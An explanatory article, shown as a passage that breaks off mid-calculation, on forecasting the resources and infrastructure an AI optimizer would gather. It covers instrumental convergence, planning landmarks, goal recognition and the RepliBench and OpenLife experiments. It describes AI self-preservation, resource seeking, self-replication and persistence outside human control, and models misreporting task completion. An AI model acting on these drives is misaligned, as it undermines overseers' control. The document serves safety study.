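# Predicting the Infrastructure an Optimizer Must Build to Satisfy a Seemingly Harmless Goal

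## Why a harmless goal can require large means

Predicting an optimizer's infrastructure means working out, before an agent starts, what it will gather and build to reach its goal. The problem arises because people who set a goal usually describe the result and leave out the means. A request for a mathematical proof includes nothing about money, computers or helpers, yet an agent working on it will need some of these and could find a use for many more. Since the early 2000s, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that a sufficiently capable agent could do enormous damage solely through the means it uses to pursue a goal that nobody would object to.

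### The basic terms

An optimizer is an agent that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve a goal. It does not need consciousness or feelings. Navigation software that compares routes and picks the quickest is an optimizer, and so is a driver who overrules it because she knows about roadworks.

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal, or subgoal, only because it helps to reach another goal. If a woman flies to Lisbon to see her sister, the visit is (near enough) her terminal goal and buying the plane ticket is an instrumental one. LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia-style entry on a forum about AI and rationality, uses plane tickets to illustrate the common mistake of treating an instrumental goal as a terminal one. Passengers buy tickets because they want to be somewhere else, and they would lose interest in tickets that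 stopped getting them there. But an observer who saw that everyone on an aircraft had bought a ticket might decide that passengers have an inborn liking for buying them.

Infrastructure here means the resources, tools, organisation and control over its surroundings that an agent sets up to reach its goal. For a household that wants fresh bread every morning, this includes flour, an oven, a baking rota and a lock that keeps the toddler out of the kitchen. A side structure is infrastructure that the task's designers neither requested nor expected. For example, a school might ask some parents to bring cakes to a fair, and the parents might set up a group chat, appoint a treasurer and open a bank account. Side structures are often harmless, and this one may even be welcome.

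Specification gaming is meeting the letter of an objective in a way its designers did not intend. An agent can do this without building any infrastructure, as a child does when her parents pay her for every book she finishes and she reads the thinnest ones first. An agent can also build infrastructure without gaming the specification, as the parents with the bank account did when they delivered exactly the cakes the school had in mind.

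### The Riemann machine and the paperclip maker

The subject began with two thought experiments. In one, people ask a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, and it takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers that would help with the search. (Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the conjecture with Anthropic's AI model Claude in November 2026.) Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* credits this thought experiment to Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, though Alignment Forum's *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him. In the other, from Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", material arranged for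 computation, and exterminates humanity in the process.

The paperclip maker comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. By superintelligence he means an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. It converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. This happens because a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake when they designed the goal. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* adds that such a machine would also make itself more intelligent, not because it values intelligence but because this would help it make more paperclips.

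In the stories about an AI seeking a proof and an AI making paperclips, the machine ends up covering the planet in equipment. Yudkowsky explains that converting the whole solar system might bring the agent only a minute improvement on its goal, but if that goal gives no weight to how the world is currently arranged, the agent has no reason to forgo the improvement. A human mathematician who would like a faster computer also wants to sleep, keep her friends and stay out of prison, and these other wants stop her long before she takes such extreme measures.

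Yudkowsky also thought the error comes from turning a subgoal into a terminal goal. People want a proof for some further reason, and they want someone to be alive to read it. The catastrophe happens when they give the machine the proof as a terminal goal, perhaps its only one, without the surrounding reasons. At the time, he was not very worried about a machine that keeps those reasons but fails to notice that it is acting against them. He thought a machine clever enough to rebuild a solar system would be clever enough to notice, and that if this kind of mistake were a serious problem, laboratories would see plenty of small instances of it first. Observation can check that last claim, unlike most claims in the early literature.

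### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro turned the stories into a general argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that almost all sufficiently sophisticated AI systems would protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and try to use them efficiently. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that an AI system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it.

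Omohundro's favourite illustration was a robot that plays chess. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he warned that even this robot would resist being shut down unless its makers designed it very carefully, because it cannot play chess when it is off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he remarked that his nine-year-old nephew could follow this reasoning and explain it to friends, while some adults at his lectures stood up red in the face to dispute it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, adds that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. Copies of itself in different places would also make the loss of any single copy less serious.

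Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the general thesis and named it instrumental convergence. Some instrumental goals are convergent in the sense that reaching them would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of terminal goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discussed five:

- Survival. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for it by still being there.
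- Keeping its present terminal goals, since a future version with different goals would work for something else.
- Better reasoning and more information.
- Better technology, meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into what the agent wants.
- Resources, for much the same reasons as technology.

Each of these instrumental goals has exceptions, and Bostrom gives several. An agent with reliable expert advice on call may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Software that can copy itself freely does not need to preserve any particular body. Yudkowsky had already described a larger exception, in which the agent reaches a goal that no later event can undo and so has no further reason to survive.

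LessWrong gives a semi-formal definition of instrumental convergence. A feature of strategies, such as gathering more resources, is instrumentally convergent if, for at least 90% of possible goals, the best strategy the agent could discover includes it. The claim is therefore about most goals by default, and one counterexample does not refute it. For example, an agent that wants to make paperclips without using superconductors will not use them, however useful they are to other agents.

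Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug like hunger. Most adults in modern societies file a tax return, whatever they want out of life, because failing to do so brings trouble that interferes with almost everything else, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The thesis therefore does not depend on machines having ambition or a taste for domination, though it does require considerable confidence about which means are useful, which critics such as the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow have examined.

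### Infrastructure profusion and perverse instantiation

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the outcome of both thought experiments "infrastructure profusion", in which an agent turns most available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at humanity's expense. He listed it alongside "perverse instantiation", in which an agent satisfies its goal in a way its programmers did not want.

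Perverse instantiation is specification gaming by a very powerful agent. The standard example, which the philosopher John Danaher retells in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, is a machine whose goal is to make people smile. The programmers expect it to tell jokes, but it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin. If the programmers forbid it to touch the muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

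One way to tell the two failures apart is to look only at the finished result. The smile machine fails this test because a frozen grin is not what anybody meant by a smile. The Riemann machine may produce the flawless proof a mathematician would want, and the harm lies entirely in what it did to get that proof.

In the IEET commentary, Danaher treats profusion as a special form of perverse instantiation, because in both cases the programmers failed to foresee a way of reaching the goal. Katja Grace's reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12* keeps them separate. The two also disagree about an agent that seizes control of its own reward signal in order to maximise it, which Grace files under perverse instantiation and Danaher under profusion. Both classifications have a point, since seizing the signal perverts the goal and guarding it afterwards requires infrastructure. Grace's separation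 is more useful for prediction, because foreseeing a perverse instantiation means asking which states of the world would satisfy the wording of the goal, while foreseeing profusion means asking what would help bring such a state about, which a better definition of "proof" doesn't answer.

### Four questions

A prediction about an agent's infrastructure has to answer four questions:

1. What can the agent not do without?
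2. What would merely raise its chance of success?
3. How much of each thing will it want?
4. How will it coordinate the work?

People who tell the Riemann story tend to confuse what a goal requires with what an optimizer would acquire because it might help. A machine needs some computing power and some way of writing down the result to prove the hypothesis, but it doesn't need the planet, as Alpöge and Claude demonstrated. That does not refute the thought experiment, because neither of them was an agent with a proof as its only terminal goal and the ability to seize whatever might help. It does show that the proof doesn't require the story's supercomputers, though such an agent might still build them to improve its chances.

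To answer the second question, a forecaster has to compare each possible means with the best alternative the agent has, rather than with doing nothing. In an example from LessWrong, a traveller could reach San Francisco on a $20,000 ticket, but she will not buy it because someone else is selling one for $400. The forecaster can easily overlook an alternative that the agent will find.

How much infrastructure an agent builds depends on how much effort building takes and how far ahead the agent looks. Grace notes that short time horizons and easily satisfied goals should make long-term investment in infrastructure less attractive than pursuing the goal directly. But Bostrom argues that even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to gather resources from far beyond it, for better calculations and stronger defences, if gathering them became easy enough. A small target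 may not limit building either, since an agent that has made its ten paperclips might keep building to be more certain of the count.

The fourth question gets the least attention in the early literature, where the agent is usually a single mind. A machine working alone needs little organisation, but a thousand machines dividing up a proof must keep track of which machine is working on each part and where to find finished results. Some difficulties remain even when the machines have identical goals. According to *Rational agents have universal drives*, each copy of a system would still usually want to preserve itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

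### Predicting without knowing the plan

A forecaster may be able to answer such questions even about an agent more capable than they are, as chess illustrates. A person would have to play as well as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, to know exactly where it would move next. A weaker player could still be confident that it would win. As a player with a known goal gets stronger, observers become less sure of its moves and more sure of the result, which LessWrong calls Vingean uncertainty, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

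An optimizer's infrastructure is easier to predict than its individual moves but harder to predict than its final result. An argument on LessWrong treats the world as an extremely complicated game in which a very strong player must first choose between "gather more resources later" and "never gather any more resources". A spectator who could not follow any of the later moves can still make a good guess at the first, because the choice is simple and nearly every way of winning involves gathering more resources. The inference also works backwards. An explorer who finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet can conclude that somebody built it without knowing what it is for, because moving matter and energy efficiently is useful for so many purposes.

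Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do: from the goal its designers successfully gave it, from the motives it inherited if they copied it from a human mind, and from the means that are useful for most goals. He was mostly interested in agents whose terminal goals are unknown. A forecaster who knows that the goal is to produce a proof or ten paperclips can predict more by combining the first method with the third.

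The method becomes less reliable as its predictions become more specific. It is fairly safe to predict that an agent will acquire resources, but not that it will mine them with pickaxes, since it may well know a better way. An agent may also abandon a convergent means when doing so serves its goal, as when a chess program defends its pawns for thirty moves and then sacrifices one to deliver checkmate. According to LessWrong, two very strong chess engines are more likely to solve a problem in the same way than two weak ones, whose individual quirks show in their play. The same goes for agents in general, so the method is least reliable for an agent that often fails to see what would be useful to it.

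## Working backwards from the goal to what every plan needs

The infrastructure an agent cannot do without is the easiest to predict, because it does not depend on how clever the agent is. If every route to a goal passes through some condition, every agent must meet that condition or fail. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading to a goal, call such conditions landmarks and have been finding them by computer since 2001. For a fully described task, their methods can prove that an agent needs, for example, power or money.

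### A planning task

Classical planning describes the world as a set of facts that are each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and lists of the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. A planning task consists of the available actions, the facts true at the start and the facts that make up the goal. A plan is any sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

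Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2004), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, write a task as a triple (A, I, G), for the actions, the initial facts and the goal facts. Taking action a in state s then gives

Result(s, a) = (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a), provided that pre(a) ⊆ s.

In other words, if the preconditions hold, the agent adds the new facts to the old ones and crosses out whatever the action destroys.

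Suppose that somebody wants a counted batch of ten paperclips, which the model represents as the single fact "counted". The workshop starts with ore, an electricity contract, fuel, a press and a camera. The agent can take seven actions:

| Action | Needs | Adds | Uses up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn | nothing | money | nothing |
| Buy wire | money | wire | money |
| Draw wire | ore, power | wire | ore |
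| Connect grid | contract | power | nothing |
| Build generator | fuel | power | fuel |
| Bend | wire, power, press | clips | wire |
| Count | clips, camera | counted | nothing |

One plan for making paperclips is to connect to the grid, make wire from ore, bend it and count the clips. Another is to earn money, buy wire, build a generator, bend the wire and count the clips. Agents following these two plans would act quite differently, but both would at some point have wire, power and clips.

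### Landmarks

A fact is a landmark if it is true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. Wire, power and clips are landmarks in the workshop, although a person asking for paperclips would probably not mention wire or power. Money is not a landmark, because an agent that draws its own wire can make clips without ever having money.

By this definition, goal facts and initial facts are automatically landmarks, since they are true at the end or the beginning of every plan. The contract and the fuel are therefore landmarks, even though the workshop could manage with only one of them. A forecaster can test whether the agent needs a starting item by removing it from the initial facts and checking whether the agent can still reach the goal. The agent cannot do so without the press, but it can without the contract because it still has fuel for a generator.

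Every plan includes connecting to the grid or building a generator, though neither is necessary by itself. Planners call a set of alternatives like this a disjunctive landmark. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010) illustrates the idea with a parcel that has to fly between two cities. If there is only one plane, the parcel must be in it at some point, but if there are two, it must be in one or the other. A forecaster can use a disjunctive landmark to predict that at least one of the alternatives will happen without saying which. Someone who wants early warning that the workshop is about to have power would need to watch both the grid connection and the fuel store.

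### Testing whether something is necessary

Hoffmann and colleagues proved that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is, in general, PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Solving it may take an enormous amount of time.

Deciding whether a task has any plan is also PSPACE-complete, and the two questions are closely related. A fact is a landmark exactly when no plan avoids it, so proving that an agent needs power requires showing that no plan works without it. Conversely, if we add two actions to any task, one that creates a magic key and another that turns the key into the goal, the key is a landmark exactly when the original task had no plan. A fast test that found every landmark could therefore also be used to determine which tasks have plans, and few computer scientists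 expect such a test to exist.

Planners use a fast but incomplete test based on the delete relaxation, a simplified version of the task in which actions never make any fact false. For example, money is still in the till after it is spent, and wire is still on the reel after it is bent. To test a fact, the planner removes every action that adds it, applies the delete relaxation and checks whether the goal is still reachable. If it is not, the fact is a landmark.

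The check is quick because facts can only accumulate. The program starts from the initial facts, takes every action whose preconditions hold, adds the results and repeats until nothing new appears. To test power, it removes "connect grid" and "build generator". The first round produces money and the second produces wire. The program then stops because bending needs power. "Counted" never appears, so power is a landmark.

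The goal also becomes unreachable if the program removes both "buy wire" and "draw wire", or if it removes "bend", which confirms that wire and clips are landmarks. If the program removes "earn" instead, the agent can still connect the grid and draw wire from the ore, so money does not pass the test.

Without the ore, the agent can't draw wire and has to buy it, so removing "earn" makes the goal unreachable. Money is now a landmark, even though the goal and the list of actions haven't changed. Whether an agent needs money can therefore depend on what materials are already available, so a forecaster who knows only the goal can't tell whether the agent will need it.

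Any landmark the test identifies is a real landmark in the model. Preconditions only require facts to be true, never false, so every plan for the original task also works in the relaxed task, where the agent never loses anything. If the agent in the relaxed task cannot reach the goal without a source of power, an agent in the original task cannot either.

The test misses some landmarks for the same reason. Suppose the workshop has ore but no fuel, and its contract provides a single battery charge, enough to draw the wire or bend it but not both. An agent that draws its own wire has no power left to bend it, so every successful plan involves buying wire, and money is a landmark. But under the delete relaxation the battery never runs down. The agent can draw the wire and bend it on the same charge, reaching the goal without any money, so the test does not identify money as a landmark. This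 gap is a problem for predicting infrastructure, since agents often gather resources because resources run out.

Some methods recover part of what the relaxation loses. Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2020), in *The More the Merrier?!*, compared five ways of extracting landmarks, including one that treats small sets of facts as single facts. If it tracked pairs, this method would show that an agent without money can never have wire and a charged battery at the same time, and so would identify the missing landmark. Because of the extra bookkeeping, recognising an agent's goal took about 20 seconds with this method, compared with about 6 with the fastest ones.

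### Finding candidates and putting them in order

Hoffmann and colleagues find likely candidates by working backwards from the goal, instead of testing every fact. The only action that adds "counted" needs clips and a camera, so both become candidates. The only action that adds clips needs wire, power and the press. Two actions can add wire, but they have no precondition in common, so this line of search stops. Richter and Westphal's planner, LAMA, can continue in some of these cases by taking one precondition from each alternative, which is how it finds that the parcel must be in one plane or the other. LAMA estimates its distance from the goal by counting the landmarks it has yet to reach, and it won its track of the 2008 International Planning Competition.

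The backward search can produce false candidates because it checks only the earliest actions that could make a fact true. In one of Hoffmann and colleagues' examples, a traveller can get from town A to town D either through E or by a longer road through B and C. The search produces E as a candidate, and the removal test then rejects it. People make the same mistake when they assume the most obvious way to do something is the only way.

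Landmarks also have an order, which can tell an observer what to look for first. Richter and Westphal distinguish several kinds of ordering, including these:

- Natural: in every plan, the first fact is true at some time before the second. Wire comes before "counted" in this sense, although the agent has used up the wire by the time it counts the clips.
- Necessary: the first fact is true in the step immediately before the agent brings about the second, every time it does so. Power and clips have this relation because bending is the only way to make clips.
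- Greedy-necessary: the first fact is true immediately before the second becomes true for the first time, but perhaps not on later occasions. A parcel that has to reach its local airport by truck will be in the truck just before it first arrives. If it flies away and comes back, it will be in a plane just before it arrives again.

Every necessary ordering is also greedy-necessary, and every greedy-necessary ordering is also natural. Planning programs usually look for greedy-necessary orderings because it helps them find more landmarks. These orderings also suit a forecaster who wants to know what will happen before an agent first gets power or money.

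An agent can break a "reasonable" ordering, but only by doing some work twice. For example, it is reasonable to load a parcel onto a truck before driving to the airport, but the driver could go there empty and come back for the parcel. A forecast based on a reasonable ordering therefore assumes that the agent is at least moderately efficient.

### Recognising a goal from its preparations

Landmarks can also help an observer infer an agent's goal from its preparations, a task known as goal recognition. The observer knows the possible actions, what was true at the start and which goals the agent might have. After seeing some of the agent's actions, the observer has to pick the most likely goal.

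The simplest scoring rule is

score(G) = landmarks of G reached so far ÷ all landmarks of G.

Suppose the agent in the workshop wants either counted paperclips or a wire fence. Leaving out the initial facts, the paperclips have four landmarks (power, wire, clips and "counted") and the fence has two (wire and the fence). If the observer sees the agent connect to the grid, the paperclips score 1/4 and the fence scores 0. If the observer sees it only buy wire, the fence scores 1/2 and the paperclips still score 1/4. The wire purchase is much weaker evidence of which goal the agent has, because both goals need wire.

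*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) developed two refinements. The first splits a goal into parts and averages the share of each part's landmarks that the agent has reached. The second gives more weight to distinctive landmarks, so a landmark shared by three candidate goals counts a third as much as one that belongs to a single goal. In the workshop, power would count fully towards the paperclips and wire would count for half.

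In the paper's example, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. The observer sees it lift the E off the A and put it on the D. The averaging rule gives RED a score of 0.66, SAD 0.58 and BED 0.54, while the weighted rule gives them 0.58, 0.44 and 0.42. Both rules score RED highest, which is correct, before the agent has touched the R. The method can also fill in steps that the observer missed. If every route to a later step passes through two earlier ones, an observer who sees the agent at the later step can count the earlier two as well.

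Pereira and colleagues proved that an observer who sees every action will always give the correct goal the highest score, possibly in a tie, as long as no candidate goal forms part of another. Instrumental goals can break this condition. If one candidate goal is to reach D and another is to reach G by way of D, D tends to score higher until the agent goes past it. So an observer who includes "have money" among the candidate goals may conclude that an agent wants money for its own sake when it is only earning money to buy wire.

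Observers seldom see everything an agent does. Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi measured accuracy as the share of problems in which the right goal was among those the method returned. With Hoffmann and colleagues' landmarks and the averaging rule, accuracy across 14 kinds of planning task was 61% when the observer saw a tenth of the actions, 86% with half of them and 99.5% with all of them. When the observations also included spurious actions, accuracy was 69% with half the plan visible. Testing every fact increased the average number of landmarks from about 19 to 37, but raised accuracy by only two percentage points when a tenth of the plan was visible.

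*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) compares landmark-based goal recognition with language models on four kinds of task. The models received a full description of each task but no worked examples. The table shows how often each method's top choices included the right goal.

| Share of actions observed | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
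|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, seems to beat the landmark method when evidence is scarce. But with 10% of the plan observed, it named an average of nearly five goals per problem, out of about 14, while the landmark method named 1.3. GPT-4o hardly improved with more evidence, which suggests that it relied mainly on how plausible each goal was in general. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time, made better use of the evidence but was still well behind the landmark method with half the plan observed.

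These benchmarks may make recognition look easier than it is. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* that similar planning programs generated the plans in all the standard collections. They produced five different plans for each goal and ran the landmark method on every one. In one example with blocks, the method recognised the goal from only one of the five plans when half the actions were visible.

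Across the whole collection, Abdelwahed and colleagues found that the method recognised the goal from all five plans in 13% of cases with a tenth of the actions visible, 54% with half of them and 93% with all of them. It recognised the goal from at least one of the five plans in 57%, 90% and 95% of cases. The first standard is harder to meet because it takes five correct answers, but the gap still suggests that the goal of an agent taking an unusual route can be hard to recognise until most of its preparations are visible.

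### When actions can fail

In classical planning every action works as described, but in a real workshop the bending machine might produce a tangle. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (Chan, Roberts and Nau, 2025) extended landmarks to tasks with uncertain outcomes. In that paper, a landmark is a condition that is true at some point in every run that reaches the goal, whatever rule the agent uses to choose its actions.

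One way to find such landmarks is to replace each uncertain action with several certain ones, one for each possible outcome. Bending becomes one action that always makes clips and another that always makes a tangle, as though the agent could choose the outcome. Every successful run of the original task corresponds to an ordinary plan in the new task, so any landmark of the new task is also a landmark of the original. Existing planning methods can find these landmarks.

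This definition excludes most precautions. A sensible driver on a bad road carries a spare tyre, but the spare is not a landmark because a lucky driver can arrive without one. A backup generator is not a landmark either if the power could stay on until the agent finishes the job, however often the grid fails. Yet we might expect a capable agent facing uncertainty to build precisely these kinds of safeguards.

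Chan and colleagues used landmarks to guide a planner that simulates many possible futures before each move. A setting controls how much weight the planner gives to the next landmark relative to the final goal. In a block-stacking problem where the gripper sometimes drops things, planners running 100 simulations per move needed about 113 moves on average without landmarks and 42 with the best setting, counting each failed run as 200 moves. Landmarks brought a statistically significant improvement in 25 of 29 problems in which the agent could always recover from its mistakes.

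Landmarks helped less often when a mistake could leave the agent stuck for good, significantly improving results in 11 of 29 problems. The worst case was a road network in which every move carried a 50% risk of a flat tyre and only some places had spares. The fastest way to the first landmark led the car onto an unsafe road. With 200 or more simulations per move, the ordinary planner always arrived, while the planners guided by landmarks arrived in only 8% to 47% of runs. A forecaster should therefore not assume that a good planner will collect what it needs in the quickest way.

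### Missing actions and useful extras

A landmark is only as reliable as the modeller's list of actions. In the workshop without ore, money was a landmark because the agent could get wire only by buying it. If the modeller adds a "take wire" action that has no preconditions and adds wire, money is no longer a landmark, because the agent can take the wire, connect the grid, bend and count without ever having money.

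The workshop may not have changed. The wire may have been within reach from the beginning, and the modeller may have left theft off the list because it was against the rules or never came to mind. But a rule against an action does not make it impossible. An optimizer whose goal gives no weight to the rule has no reason to prefer buying wire to taking it. Researchers have since tested how AI agents behave when the permitted route to a goal is blocked.

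Leaving out actions makes things look more necessary than they are. If the modeller adds an action, all the old plans still work and new ones may appear, so the list of landmarks can get shorter but not longer. Power is still a landmark after the modeller adds "take wire", but it would not be after adding "take clips". If the modeller leaves out so many actions that no plan reaches the goal, every fact becomes a landmark by definition. A forecaster who knows fewer actions than the agent will therefore tend to overestimate what it needs, and may guard something it can do without, such as the money in the till when the agent can take wire from the shelf.

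Even with a complete list of actions, we could find only the minimum an agent needs. In classical planning the goal is either true or false, so a second camera has no value once the first has counted the clips. An optimizer designed to increase its certainty about the count might well install one, along with a reserve of fuel and a lock on the door. Landmarks also omit quantities, so "power" is the same fact whether the agent draws a kilowatt or a power station's entire output.

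To predict these extras, a forecaster needs a measure of usefulness, such as POWER, which averages the value an agent can get from a state across many possible goals.

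## Listing and counting requirements by expert analysis

A landmark test needs a complete list of possible actions, and nobody has one for the internet or the world economy. Forecasters instead ask experts to split an outcome into the capabilities and resources it seems to require, then split each of those again until the pieces are small enough to test or count. This method can handle much larger problems than the paperclip workshop, but the results are limited by what the experts know and can imagine.

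### Fault trees

Safety engineers draw this kind of breakdown as a fault tree. It starts with one event at the top, usually an accident, and branches downwards into causes. An event above an AND junction requires all the causes directly below it, while any one cause is enough at an OR junction. A kitchen fire requires fuel, air and a source of heat, so these meet at an AND junction. The heat could come from a gas ring or a faulty plug, so these meet at an OR junction.

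The branches of an AND junction resemble landmarks, and an OR junction resembles a disjunctive landmark. A planning program can prove that every plan in its model includes a landmark, but an AND junction depends on an engineer's judgement that every branch is necessary.

A fault tree also lets people study an event without causing it. An engineer can check the plug and the gas ring separately without destroying the kitchen. This is very useful when the event is dangerous, such as an AI system copying itself across the internet.

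### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, used a modified fault tree to study that event, which it calls autonomous replication. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, covers four capabilities that the Institute thinks an AI agent would need:

- Obtaining model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.
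- Replicating onto compute, or setting itself up on other computers.
- Obtaining resources, meaning the money or computing power to run new copies.
- Persistence, or keeping its access to those computers and staying out of human control for long periods.

When a program copies itself, the copy stops running if nobody pays for its computer or if somebody switches it off. Most people describing the process would mention the weights and the new computers, but they might well leave out money and persistence.

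The Institute's researchers kept dividing these capabilities until they had 20 families of tasks that they could set an AI agent. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such tests, counts 86 individual tasks in these families. In one family, the agent has to open an account with a cloud computing company. In another, it has to get past the kind of identity check that banks use. In one of the hardest families, a copy of the agent must make a working copy of itself. The researchers ran the tasks in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

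The researchers tested seven leading models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when tested on only the hardest variants. Models did well with clearly laid-out interfaces, such as cloud companies' websites, and had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the identity check. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to obtain weights protected by realistic security.

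These percentages are higher than single-attempt success rates would be, because a model got ten attempts at each task and needed only one success. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts has only a 6.7% chance on any single attempt, since 1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.067.

Scores have risen quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They were still best at obtaining money and computing power, and weakest at installing copies and keeping them running.

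### From the parts to the whole

The Institute concludes that a model probably cannot replicate by itself if it cannot perform all the tasks. It does not conclude that a model that can perform them all can replicate, because the model might still fail to put them together.

The negative conclusion assumes that a model that fails a task was unable to do it. Some models reported finishing a task when they had taken no action. Others identified their environment as simulated and refused to continue. Such failures reveal little about a model's capabilities, so a developer who relies on low scores as evidence of safety also has to read the transcripts.

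The positive conclusion is weaker still, because the chances of failure at each step compound. An agent with an independent 80% chance of completing each of four necessary steps has a 41% chance of completing all four. If its chance at each step is 6.7%, it completes all four about once in 50,000 tries. It may be able to repeat a failed step, but not if the first failure alerts somebody.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) takes a more confident view, treating the combined success rates of the smaller tasks as an effective estimate of a model's ability to replicate. The accuracy of that estimate depends heavily on how the rates are combined. A model's chance of completing the whole chain can't be higher than its chance of completing the hardest step, so an average can be misleading. For example, a model that always succeeds at three necessary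 steps and never at the fourth has an average score of 75% but no chance of replicating.

In October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* compared RepliBench with a more favourable study that tested fewer but more integrated scenarios. The review concluded that neither study showed an AI sustaining its own replication through a realistic series of obstacles, and that the gap between performing the separate steps and completing the whole process "remains substantial".

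Anthropic published an experiment on the whole chain the same month, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). It found that small models could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger model that anyone can download, completed the chain in four of five trials on a simplified test network (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. The trials therefore showed that GLM-5.2 could combine the steps only after the researchers had removed some of the obstacles.

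### Six agents that had to earn a living

Money is an obvious requirement to list, and it was extremely hard to get in an experiment outside the laboratory. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents long-term memory, internet access and a means of payment, and left them to support themselves. Every use of the underlying language model cost money, and the researchers counted an agent that ran out as dead. The starting balance was $600. None of the agents earned enough to continue before exhausting it, so on 9 May 2026 the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day.

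The agents still kept busy. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another, sami, wrote essays. After their mass posting online drew little response and some abuse, the agents shifted towards writing that only they could produce. Around the 79th day, sami put 20 of its essays on sale as a book, and six days later a stranger bought a copy for $5. This was the first money any of the agents had earned by itself, and it equalled a third of one day's allowance.

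A forecaster could easily overlook some of their costs. Early in the experiment, a timer woke sami every five minutes, including at night. Each waking cost a few cents, and most of the daily budget went to waking up and going back to sleep.

Masumori and colleagues blame the shortfall partly on the agents' software, which was not yet good enough at sustained, self-directed work, and partly on the outside world. Websites are designed for human users who have a phone number and can pass a test meant to keep programs out. The researchers had to create accounts for the agents and repair things that broke. They improved the software during the experiment, but the agents still could not earn enough to support themselves.

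A RepliBench task specifies the problem, such as opening a particular account or persuading a particular person. The OpenLife agents had to work out which problems were worth solving, and Masumori and colleagues found them markedly weaker at this than at solving problems they were given. When experts turn "obtain resources" into a set of test tasks, they do part of the work of identifying problems for the agent.

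OpenLife was not a controlled experiment. The researchers kept changing the software, and they removed a standard instruction that told the agents not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. Removing it makes the experiment poor evidence of what agents pursue by default, but if anything it should have made these agents try harder to earn money. Stronger models now exist and might well do better, though they would face the same phone checks.

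### Counting indirect requirements

RepliBench and OpenLife concern whether an agent can get what it needs. Forecasters also want to know how much it needs, including what it needs to make other things. For example, a factory that makes machines uses electricity, the power station uses machines, and making those takes more electricity.

The economist Wassily Leontief won a Nobel Prize for a method that adds up this whole chain. Input-output analysis begins with a table of how much of each product goes into one unit of every other. Here is a very small economy:

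| To make one unit of | Electricity used | Machines used |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Machines | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Suppose that an agent wants 100 machines to keep. Economists call this the final demand, as opposed to whatever the economy uses up along the way. If e is the total output of electricity and m the total output of machines, then

e = 0.1e + 0.3m

m = 0.2e + 0.1m + 100.

The first equation gives e = m/3. Substituting this into the second gives m = 120, and so e = 40. The economy has to make 120 machines and 40 units of electricity for the agent to end up with 100 machines.

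With hundreds of products, economists write the same calculation using matrices:

total output = (I − A)⁻¹ × final demand.

A holds the input requirements, with one column for each product being made, and I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. For this economy,

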